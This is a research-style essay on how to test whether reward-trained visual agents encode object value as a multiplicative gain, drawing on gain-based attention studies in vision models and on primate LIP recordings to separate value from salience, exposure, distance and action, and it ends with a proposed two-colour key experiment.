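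Two published results come close to this test. *Gain modulation of actions selection without synaptic relearning* (2025) simulates a ten-unit network that jumps between states, each represented by two neighbouring active units. Punishment lowers the gain of units on the punished branch. The network still activated the later states of that branch in 11 per cent of trials after a 10 per cent cut in gain, in 1 per cent after a 50 per cent cut, and in none after a 66 per cent cut. The effect is graded, as a gain on choice should be, but the modellers built the gain in, and the network does not process images.

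Adding and subtracting the maze agent's cheese vector is a rough version of this test in a trained agent. Subtracting the vector corresponds to a factor of 0 and adding it to a factor of 2, although the match is only approximate once the mouse has left its starting square. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector lowered the median log-odds of moving towards the cheese from 1.5 to −3.5. Adding it changed almost nothing, although an equal increase in the log-odds would have raised the probability above 99 per cent. The effect seems to saturate near the normal level of the response, which is poor evidence for a graded gain, but medians over 100 mazes could hide a gradual effect in some of them.

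### What a uniform offset should do

The Heist agent changed its target when the student added the same number to every activation in a layer. Whether this is evidence for a multiplicative gain depends on how later layers compare objects. Suppose each object's score is a weighted sum of the activations at its location, with the same weights everywhere. Adding $\delta$ to every activation then raises every object's score by the same amount, $\delta \sum_c w_c$.

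With scores of 3 and 2, the agent chooses the better object 73 per cent of the time. If the weights sum to 0.5, adding 4.8 to every activation raises the scores to 5.4 and 4.4 and leaves that percentage unchanged. Multiplying every activation by 1.5 instead gives scores of 4.5 and 3, which raises the percentage to 82, and neither edit can reverse the agent's preference.

In Heist, an offset of 4.8 did reverse the preference from blue to green. The later layers therefore don't simply compare the objects' levels, probably because the offset shifts the thresholds of the ReLUs that follow.

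A network could even use the level to identify its target without treating a higher level as more important. Suppose later layers score an object by how close its level $r$ is to 3:

$$\text{score} = -\mathrm{ReLU}(r-3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3-r)$$

A blue key at level 3 scores 0 and a green key at level 1 scores −2, so the agent prefers blue. Adding 2 to every response moves the blue key to 5 and the green key to 3, and the agent now prefers green. This network has a shared-magnitude code, but magnitude doesn't represent importance. Scaling only the blue key's response would show this. Doubling it to 6 lowers the key's score to −3, so the agent switches to green, whereas under a gain it should want the blue key more.

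### Gains inserted into vision models

When an experimenter adds the gain to a network, the form of the code is known in advance. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, did this with VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to classify photographs. They replaced its last layer with 20 detectors, each for one category, such as padlocks or bathtubs. The test images were hard because each combined two overlaid photographs or four in a grid. Without attention, the detectors were right 64.4 per cent of the time on overlaid images and 55.6 per cent on grids, compared with 50 per cent by chance for both.

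For each channel $k$ and category, they calculated a tuning value $t_k$. It is the channel's mean response to the category minus its mean response to all categories, divided by its standard deviation across images. They then compared two ways of attending to the category, where $I_k$ is the input to the ReLU:

$$x_k = (1 + \beta t_k)\,\mathrm{ReLU}(I_k) \qquad\text{or}\qquad x_k = \mathrm{ReLU}(I_k + \mu\beta t_k)$$

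Here $\beta$ is the strength of attention and $\mu$ is the layer's average activity, which keeps the added amount in proportion. Multiplying activity to raise some channels and lower others generally worked best. At the last convolutional layer, this improved accuracy by 18.8 percentage points on overlaid images and 22.8 on grids. These gains are best cases, because Lindsay and Miller picked the best strength for each category and layer. Scaling activity without regard to tuning did not help.

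This gain differs from the one defined for objects. With $\beta = 0.75$, it multiplies the response of a channel with a tuning value of 0.4 by 1.3, and that of a channel with a tuning value of −0.4 by 0.7. Two channels that both responded at 10 now respond at 13 and 7, so the activation vector changes direction. Plotting new responses against old ones in a single channel would still show a perfect gain, so claiming a common gain requires comparing the slopes of many channels.

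Lindsay and Miller also compared each channel's tuning with its gradients, which measure how changing the channel's activity would affect the classification. The correlation between tuning and gradients rose from about 0.2 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. Some channels that responded strongly to a category had negative gradients for it, so making them more active made the network less likely to report that category. A channel in an agent could likewise respond more to a valuable key and still steer the agent away from it, which is another reason to run the scaling test after the fit.

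When Lindsay and Miller applied attention at an early layer according to units' tuning, the resulting pattern of scaling faded in later layers. When they instead used gradients to choose the early changes, those changes didn't look like tuned gain at the layer where they were made, but a clear pattern of tuned gain appeared in the final layer. Finding a gain in a late layer therefore doesn't show that the network applies one there.

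A test may also need to detect small changes in activity. In the model, attention changed activity by 28.5 per cent on average at $\beta = 0.75$, but a change of about 5 per cent was enough to reproduce the improvement that people show when told what to look for. If agents use gains that small, a rough plot of a few frames could easily miss them.

### Separating a gain from its side effects

A gain applied to one part of an image also changes what later units respond to. A unit that receives input from both inside and outside that part now depends more on the inside, as though its receptive field (the part of the image that affects it) had moved. Brains show both the gain and the receptive field shift during attention, and either might explain why attention improves performance. Fox, Birman and Gardner (2023) used a network to separate the two effects in *Gain, not concomitant changes in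 spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*.

Seven people looked for an object, such as a Ferris wheel, in a grid of four photographs. On half the trials, a cue showed which photograph could contain it. To reach the same level of performance, they needed to see the grid for 155 milliseconds without the cue and only 38 with it. Fox and colleagues gave the same task to CORnet-Z, a four-layer network modelled on the visual cortex. In place of a cue, they multiplied the input by a gain that was highest at the centre of the relevant photograph and fell off smoothly around it. A peak gain of 4 improved the network's performance about as much as the cue improved people's.

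They then built versions of the network with only one of the effects. They measured performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a grid with the object scores higher than a grid without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Change to the network | Median AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Hill of gain with a peak of 4 | 0.80 |
| Shifted receptive fields only | 0.71 |
| Shrunken receptive fields only | 0.69 |
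| Altered receptive-field structure only | 0.69 |
| Equal gain across the cued photograph | 0.78 |
| Hill of gain, divided out again at the last layer | 0.72 |
| No gain until the last layer, then multiplied in | 0.79 |

The last two rows are the most useful for work on agents. Multiplying by the gain was enough to produce the benefit, and dividing by the gain removed nearly all of the benefit. Researchers could use the same two edits to test whether a gain explains an agent's preference for the 10-point key.

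In this network, the gain worked by selecting the cued photograph over the others. The detectors used an average over the whole grid. If the four photographs drive the network equally, the cued one supplies 25 per cent of that average, and a gain of 4 across it would raise its share to 57 per cent. When Fox and colleagues let the detectors use only the part of the last layer that corresponded to the cued photograph, performance was better even without the gain, and adding the gain didn't improve it.

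That makes the result depend on the readout. One reviewer, Kendrick Kay, raised this objection in the comments published with the paper, arguing that moving every receptive field onto the cued photograph ought to help. Fox and colleagues agreed that large enough shifts could help, and limited their claim to shifts of the size that the gain causes. They also tested a readout with separate weights for each position, which is closer to the IMPALA agent's. The gain still raised this readout's AUC from 0.68 to 0.78.

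An experimenter who scales an object's response in a maze should use the same factor across the whole response, because a factor that fades towards the edges could shift the object's apparent location. The factor can also change as it passes through a network. In CORnet-Z it stayed about the same from layer to layer, but when Fox and colleagues raised activations to the power of 3.8 and then normalised them, a gain of 1.1 became 1.37 after one layer. The lack of such amplification in the original network may be why it needed a peak gain of 4, whereas attention in monkeys typically changes responses by 20 to 40 per cent.

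Work on hearing suggests that a gain's place in the network matters too. The model in *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures* computes a gain for each feature from its average response to a cue, then applies these gains to a mixture of sounds. Versions with gains only in early or only in late stages matched human performance less well, and by one measure late gains alone did worse than no gains. The study measured how closely the model's successes and failures resembled people's rather than how well the model performed, so this result may not conflict with Lindsay and Miller's success at the last convolutional layer.

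All these modellers either built the gain into the network or gave the network a mechanism for producing it. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* points out that multiplicative scaling is an effective way to implement attention, but that training can find the changes a network needs without copying the brain. The success of a built-in gain is therefore not evidence that reward training would produce one in an agent without such a mechanism.

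### Agents with a built-in gain

Some reward-trained agents have an explicit multiplication step, so an analyst can check whether a test detects a gain that is known to be there. *Selective Particle Attention* (Blakeman and Mareschal, 2020) multiplied each of the 512 channels at the end of VGG-16 by its own attention weight, which was the same at every position. A reinforcement-learning network then used the result to estimate value and choose actions. VGG-16 had no further training, so $f(s)$ stayed fixed while the weights changed with the task.

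The agent finds these weights with 250 guesses, called particles. Each particle is a list of 512 ones and zeros that marks some channels as useful. From time to time the agent replaces some particles with new ones that favour the currently most active channels, which is a form of visual salience. It then uses each particle in turn as the attention weights, and compares the predicted value with the return. If $\delta_i$ is the squared error of particle $i$, its chance of being copied is proportional to

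$$e^{-\tau(\delta_i - \delta_{\min})}$$

With $\tau = 10$, as in the experiments, and only two particles with errors of 0.1 and 0.4, the particle with the lower error gets 95 per cent of the copies. The final attention weights are the average of all the particles, scaled to add up to 1.

In one task, the agent saw three photographs from different categories, such as leopards, faces and soccer balls, and got 1 point for choosing the one from the rewarded category, which could change every 50 trials. In the test phase, Blakeman and Mareschal froze all the network's weights, so only attention could adapt. The agent did almost as well as an ideal observer that remembers the last rewarded category, and the agent's attention weights changed when the rewarded category did. A version with equal attention to every channel did much worse, though it had no way to adapt in the test phase.

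In this agent, the image and the visual weights stay the same when the reward changes, so plotting any attended channel's output after the multiplication against its earlier output should give a straight line through zero. If a test fails to find the gain here, we can't trust it when it finds no gain in another agent.

The agent also shows how a real gain can fail to represent object value. The weights favour channels that help predict the return, and a channel that reliably predicted a penalty would help as much as one that predicted a reward. The weights apply to channels, not objects, so an unrewarded photograph that shares features with the rewarded one gets some of the same gain. And because the weights sum to 1, a channel's weight can change just because other channels are added or dropped. If every particle marks the same 128 channels, each has a weight of 1/128, and dropping half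 of them doubles the weight of each remaining channel.

The weights also weren't the same each time a category became the target. Blakeman and Mareschal suggest that the first few photographs in a block, and the previous target, affect which channels the agent picks. So a category could have a different gain in each block even if its reward stayed the same.

They contrast their design with self-attention, which other agents use, including the one in Mott and colleagues (2019). Self-attention usually multiplies all the features at one location by a single weight, which is closer to a common gain on an object. But it is trained together with the visual features, so the features may already encode part of an object's value before the multiplication. An analyst would have to apply the test both before and after the multiplication.

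### The missing experiment

A limited search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no direct test for a gain in a plain reward-trained visual agent. The closest recent study uses supervised learning. Leem, Keil and colleagues (2026), in *Associative Emotional Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to rate how pleasant a picture is on a scale from 1 to 9. They then showed it striped patches together with emotional photographs, and it had to predict each photograph's rating. Stripes at 45 degrees always appeared with unpleasant photographs and stripes at 135 degrees with pleasant ones. Afterwards, they showed it the stripes alone.

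The stripes took on some of the photographs' emotional value, and the network's responses to the two became more similar. But Leem and colleagues kept the VGG-16 layers frozen, so no gain could develop in the main visual pathway. They measured the change in the trainable layers by counting the units that responded to both stripes and photographs and by correlating the two sets of responses, but a correlation can't distinguish a gain from an offset.

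Their design would suit the missing test quite well. They recorded the network's ratings for 13 orientations from 0 to 180 degrees, the range of views the fit requires. A follow-up could train the visual layers as well, using reward in place of ratings, and plot each channel's responses to the 13 orientations after training against its responses before. A set of patterns left out of training would show how far the channels' units had drifted anyway.

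## Ruling out other explanations of a value signal

A channel that responds more strongly to a better object may encode something else that rises with the object's value. Neuroscientists faced this problem in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey's parietal cortex that helps direct attention and eye movements. Each LIP neuron responds to objects in one region of the visual field, and it fires more when an object there predicts more reward. Several groups concluded that these neurons represent how much the monkey would gain by looking at the object.

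Leathers (2015) explains in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* why neural activity that rises with reward doesn't necessarily represent value. A larger reward also increases attention and motivation, so activity that reflects either one will rise too. In 2004, John Maunsell, whose recordings with McAdams had shown that attention acts as a gain on neural responses, cautioned that apparent reward signals in LIP might reflect attention, and that apparent attention signals might reflect reward. Roesch and Olson even found that activity in some muscles, which don't make economic decisions, correlated with value.

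An agent trained only with positive rewards has the same problem. An object that gives reward $r$ has value $r$ and motivational salience $|r|$, which is the size of the reward regardless of its sign. If every object gives either 0 points or 1, then $r$ and $|r|$ are equal for every object, and no analysis of the activations can separate value from salience.

### Adding penalties

To separate value from motivational salience, Leathers and Carl Olson added pictures that threatened a penalty in a 2012 study. On each trial, a monkey saw two pictures for half a second, one on each side. About a second later, it chose one by looking to that side. Each picture stood for a small amount of water, three times that amount, a short penalty or a long one. The penalty was having to stare at a small copy of the picture, for 1 or 8 seconds in one monkey and 0.4 or 3.2 seconds in the other. If LIP neurons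 encode value, they should respond least to the picture that threatens the long penalty. If they encode motivational salience, they should respond strongly both to that picture and to the one that promises the large reward.

In the first quarter of a second after the pictures appeared, the 67 neurons recorded in the two monkeys fired 21 per cent more for a large reward than for a small one, and 31 per cent more for a large penalty than for a small one. The monkeys nearly always chose the better option, so they knew what the pictures meant. When both options were penalties, the neurons whose region contained the larger one fired more, even though the monkey then looked away from it. Neither the picture's value nor the coming eye movement can explain this stronger firing.

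The pictures that signaled a large penalty to one monkey signaled a small reward to the other. In both monkeys, the large-penalty pictures produced the stronger response, so the pictures' appearance is unlikely to explain the difference. The outcome on the opposite side had only a weak and inconsistent effect, which is evidence against general arousal as the explanation.

An average over neurons could still mislead, because a mixture of reward neurons and penalty neurons would also respond to both. Leathers therefore scored each neuron separately and found that most fired more for both the larger reward and the larger penalty. He also found that neurons in the amygdala fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as a value code predicts, so the same test can give either result.

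Other LIP researchers objected in a published comment that Leathers and Olson had drawn conclusions about the whole decision from a brief period at the start of each trial. They also pointed out that the later activity lacked features that many laboratories had found in LIP, which raises some doubt about how typical these neurons were. In his thesis, Leathers limits the claim to activity early in the decision. This is considerably narrower than saying that LIP doesn't encode value at all, but the penalty result still holds.

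A second experiment used reward pictures that looked nearly the same. The early reward effect in LIP disappeared, while amygdala neurons still distinguished the pictures. Leathers concluded that LIP's early response depends on pictures becoming eye-catching through their link with reward. He acknowledges that LIP might instead encode the value of whichever picture the monkey thinks it sees.

Monkeys may also have had more exposure to the large-penalty picture than to the others, because they spent several seconds looking at it while serving the penalty. Exchanging the pictures between monkeys doesn't remove this difference, because the large penalty always involved more looking.

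### Good and bad objects in a network

Giving an agent penalties is easy, but the results are harder to interpret than in LIP. In a network with ReLUs, good and bad objects may activate different units, so the average activity across units can look like motivational salience even if no single unit encodes it.

The analyst therefore has to test each channel separately, as Leathers did with neurons. A motivational salience channel responds to both good and bad objects. A pair of channels, one for good objects and one for bad, together contain the full value, but it becomes a single number only when a later layer subtracts one from the other. In that case, removing the bad-object channel should make the agent avoid bad objects less without changing how it pursues good ones.

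### Rivals and their controls

Penalties don't deal with the other quantities that can imitate a value signal.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | Control | When to arrange it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational salience | Good and bad objects both get a strong response | Include penalties | Before training |
| Visual salience | The response follows colour, size or contrast, whatever the reward | Swap the rewarded colour between agents; record the untrained network | Before training |
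| Frequency of exposure | The response follows how often the agent has met the object | Force equal numbers of encounters, or make a worthless object common | Before training |
| Distance or time to reward | The response rises as the agent gets closer | Vary distance and reward independently | In the test frames, if training covered the combinations |
| The next action | The response changes when the object, or the route to it, changes sides | Put the object on every side, and include routes that first lead away from it | In the test frames, if training covered such layouts |
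| State value | Adding a better object elsewhere raises the response to this one | Change only the other object | In the test frames, if the agent has learned about several objects |

Test frames can't separate value from colour if red objects were always good in training, or value from familiarity if the agent met one object a hundred times as often as another. The untrained network also can't be recovered later without its initial weights or the seed that produced them. The Pong experiment with two balls included a colour swap, but the two greys were too similar to make it a strong control.

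### Size can change the preference itself

Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues (2018) built *Psychlab*, a simulated psychology laboratory inside a 3D game, where an agent stands in front of a screen and answers by looking at things on it. They tested UNREAL, an agent with an actor, a critic and extra training tasks such as predicting the next reward. It learned faster when the letter it had to point at was large.

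The researchers then showed UNREAL two objects at once, a target worth 2 points if the agent looked at it and a lure worth 1. When the two were the same size, UNREAL tended to learn to choose the target. When the lure was larger, it tended to settle on the lure and earn half as much. The target was always on the left and the lure on the right, so the agent may have learned sides instead of objects, but only the size differed between the two versions.

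Leibo and colleagues suggest that this comes from sharing filters across the image. The update to a filter $w$ adds up contributions from every position $p$:

$$\Delta w \propto \sum_p \delta_p\, x_p$$

where $x_p$ is the patch of input at that position and $\delta_p$ is the training signal there. For illustration, suppose the target covers 4 positions and the lure 16, and that each position contributes in proportion to the reward. The target contributes $4 \times 2 = 8$ and the lure $16 \times 1 = 16$. At first, the filters would learn twice as much about the object that is worth half as much. An agent that then starts choosing the lure gets little further experience of the target. This is a plausible account, and training a network whose filters differ from place to place would test it.

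An untrained network can't serve as the control here, because the size effect arises during training. An agent trained without reward, like the one that played Catch, can't serve as the control either. The experimenter has to swap the objects' sizes between agents before training and then measure each agent's choices. Otherwise, a strong response to the larger object might correctly reflect a preference that its size created, and an analyst who compared the response with the points in the game's code wouldn't understand it.

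Contrast needs similar care, because two objects that look equally clear to an experimenter may not be equally clear to the agent. When UNREAL had to find the gap in a ring, it was less accurate than a person at moderate contrasts and more accurate at the lowest ones, though the comparison is rough because only one person, a member of the research team, took the test. Visual salience and reward could also interact, which a study that varies only one at a time can't detect. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* points out that earlier research on LIP had examined the two effects separately.

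### Objects the agent avoids

Exposure is the hardest alternative explanation to control for, because the agent's behavior partly determines it. A trained agent seeks out the object worth $+1$, occasionally touches the one worth $0$, and avoids the one worth $-1$. It therefore touches higher-value objects more often, even if the game places all three equally often.

Leathers and Olson had a similar difficulty, because a monkey that always chooses well never serves a large penalty. If the monkey looked away too early on a trial that included a penalty, they imposed that penalty, or the larger one if there were two. This kept the monkeys familiar with the outcomes they avoided. An experimenter could do the same for an agent by starting some training episodes in a corridor blocked by a single object, with each object appearing there equally often.

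Forced encounters don't equalise all exposure, because an agent that avoids a trap may still see it in thousands of frames. The experimenter should therefore count appearances and touches separately. The experimenter can also compare a common, worthless object with a rare object worth 1 point. If the common object produces a weaker response, exposure alone is a poor explanation of the signal.

### Distance and time to reward

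In a first-person game, an object fills more of the screen as the agent approaches, so its visual salience rises together with its nearness and the state value. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents with PPO in such a world. The agents searched for food, and each of ten kinds of object changed their satiety by a fixed amount between −25 and +50. Satiety could not exceed 100 and fell steadily, and an agent died when its satiety reached zero. The reward at every frame was the agent's current satiety.

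Some of these agents had memory, and some received their satiety as an extra input. The researchers tried to predict the critic's estimate from satiety and the time until the next meal. In agents with neither memory nor the extra input, the time until the next meal was highly predictive, but satiety was not. In agents with the extra input but no memory, the two together explained about three quarters of the variation in the estimate. If a hidden unit's activity rose whenever the agent neared good food, an analyst could easily mistake it for a food detector when it was actually helping the critic estimate how soon the agent would eat.

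The prediction can't show which of these the unit encodes. An agent hurries towards good food and avoids bad food, so the time until the next meal depends on what the agent sees. The experimenter therefore needs to choose distances and rewards independently. With a discount factor of 0.9, a 2-point key has the same discounted value as a 1-point key when it is about 6.6 steps farther away. In frames where the two discounted values are nearly equal, a channel for discounted value should respond about equally to both keys, a channel for object value should respond more to the 2-point key, and a channel for nearness should respond more to the 1-point key.

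Varying a foraging agent's satiety also changes what food is worth to it, without changing the food's image or retraining the network. Food that gives 50 adds the full amount if the agent's satiety is 40, but only 10 if it is 90. The agents with the extra input often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and ate it later, and they wasted less food than the others. Satiety also helped predict the value estimates of agents with memory but no extra input, so these agents had some information about it. They still wasted more food than agents without memory, so information inside a network does not necessarily improve the behaviour it is relevant to.

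In these networks, satiety enters after the convolutional layers, so a convolutional channel's response to a given frame can't depend on how hungry the agent is. Any adjustment of the food's value for hunger has to happen in later layers. Sokoloski and colleagues studied the critic's estimate and didn't look for this adjustment. One way to look for it would be to keep the frame fixed, change only the satiety input and find the first layer where the response to the food changes.

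Their simplest version of the game would be poorly suited to studying the visual layers, though, because all the nourishing objects were red apples and all the poisonous ones were blue apples, so colour and sign always went together.

### The action and the whole situation

Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, gave agents and mice the same task. They had to move an object around a square arena until it reached a reward zone in the middle. The state value of a location $s$ was

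$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\,T-t}\right]$$

where $T-t$ is the number of time steps left before the reward. In the basic task, state value is therefore just a measure of the time to reward, and no control can separate the two.

In another version, one half of the zone gave mice ten times as much water as the other half. More units in both the agents and the mice then preferred locations on the better side. Suhaimi and colleagues compared this with the other pair of sides, where the reward didn't differ, and report that how often the object visited each place didn't fully explain the tuning. The shift is good evidence that the amount of reward affects spatial tuning, but it concerns places rather than objects, and the agents and mice would also have changed their routes.

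To rule out a response to the water reward itself, the researchers withheld it on a random half of the trials. Of the mouse neurons tuned to the reward zone, 45 per cent kept their tuning, and the researchers concluded that these encoded state value. This test wouldn't help with a plain agent, because the reward isn't part of its input, so withholding it can't change any activation once the weights are frozen.

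In another control, they made the object move at random, whatever the agent or mouse did. In the agent, the number of units tuned to the policy fell nearly to zero, while the number tuned to state value fell only moderately. The mice gave a similar result. This makes it unlikely that the state-value units were merely encoding the next action. The signal in mice was small, though. About 23 per cent of spatially tuned neurons matched the state value, compared with 18 per cent expected by chance.

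Mistakes can also separate action from value. In *Neural Correlates of Temporal Credit Assignment in the Parietal Lobe*, monkeys sometimes chose the worse of two targets, so the better target was not always the one they looked at. For 96 LIP neurons, the analysis fitted

$$\text{firing rate} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{direction} + \beta_2\,\text{value}$$

where direction and value are each 0 or 1. A neuron that only encodes the eye movement has a $\beta_2$ near zero. Trained agents make few mistakes, but a maze can do the same job. If the key lies to the left and the only route to it starts to the right, a channel for moving left and a channel for an object on the left give different answers.

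The remaining explanation is that the signal reflects the value of the whole situation, or state value. *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making in Lateral Intraparietal* compared trials where both targets had a high value with trials where both had a low value. LIP neurons fired more when both were high, even though neither target was better than the other, so they don't encode only relative value. But raising the value of both targets also raises the state value, so this comparison alone can't show whether the neurons respond to the value of the target in their own region or to the combined value of both targets.

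In *Separable Influences of Reward on Visual Processing and Choice*, Soltani, Rakhshan and colleagues found an effect that did depend on the total value of the options. Two monkeys chose between moving patterns for juice. The motion was unrelated to the reward, but it pulled the monkeys' eye movements slightly in its direction, and the researchers used this pull to measure how strongly the monkeys processed the motion. The monkeys' choices depended on the difference between the two values, while their sensitivity to motion depended on the sum. If the values rise from 3 and 1 to 5 and 3, the difference stays at 2 but the sum doubles from 4 to 8. Reward can evidently affect visual processing without favouring the better object.

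The experimenter can show an agent the red key beside a worthless object and then beside a better key. A response that encodes only the red key's value should be the same in both cases. The comparison is best made within one trained agent, since retraining can change the response to an object even when its value hasn't changed. The frames should also contain the same number of objects, since a rival explanation for the signals in Heist was that keys disappeared from the screen.

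### A design with two colours

A small experiment can include most of these controls. Each maze contains a red key and a blue key, one of which gives $+1$ while the other gives 0 or $-1$. There are four groups of agents, one for each way of assigning the rewards to the colours. Touching the $+1$ key ends the episode, while touching the other key only removes that key. If the 0 key also ended the episode, an agent that touched it would lose the chance to earn a point, so the key's object value would be negative.

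In the test frames, the red key is on the left and the blue key on the right, each three steps away. The table shows how strongly different kinds of channel would respond at the red key. The numbers are invented, and 1 is the resting level.

| What the channel encodes | Red +1, blue 0 | Red 0, blue +1 | Red +1, blue −1 | Red −1, blue +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object value | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Motivational salience | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
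| Good objects only | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bad objects only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Red colour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Number of touches in training | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Moving left | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| State value or time to reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each frame has a $+1$ key three steps away, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the state value is 0.73 in every group. This separates state value from object value, but several other rows are identical, and the remaining controls have to separate them.

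Swapping the keys' positions reverses the pattern for moving left but not the pattern for good objects. Measuring activity at the blue key in the same frames distinguishes colour from state value, because the colour channel drops to its resting level there, while a state-value channel stays active across the whole map. Touches during training match object value exactly, so only forced encounters can distinguish the two. If all the agents had touched both keys equally often, the row for touches would be flat.

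Each group needs several seeds because agents that differ only in their seed can rely on different colours. Ten seeds per group would mean training 40 agents. Channels in separate agents don't correspond to one another, so the experimenter should compare how many channels of each kind the agents have and how strong those channels are, not the response of a particular channel such as channel 18.

Real channels will probably mix several of these quantities. To separate them, the analyst can extend the regression used for LIP, with terms for $r$, $|r|$, colour, side and the number of touches. The correlation between $r$ and $|r|$ across the eight combinations of group and key is 0.17, low enough for the regression to estimate their effects separately. Without the two groups that include a penalty, the correlation would be 1.
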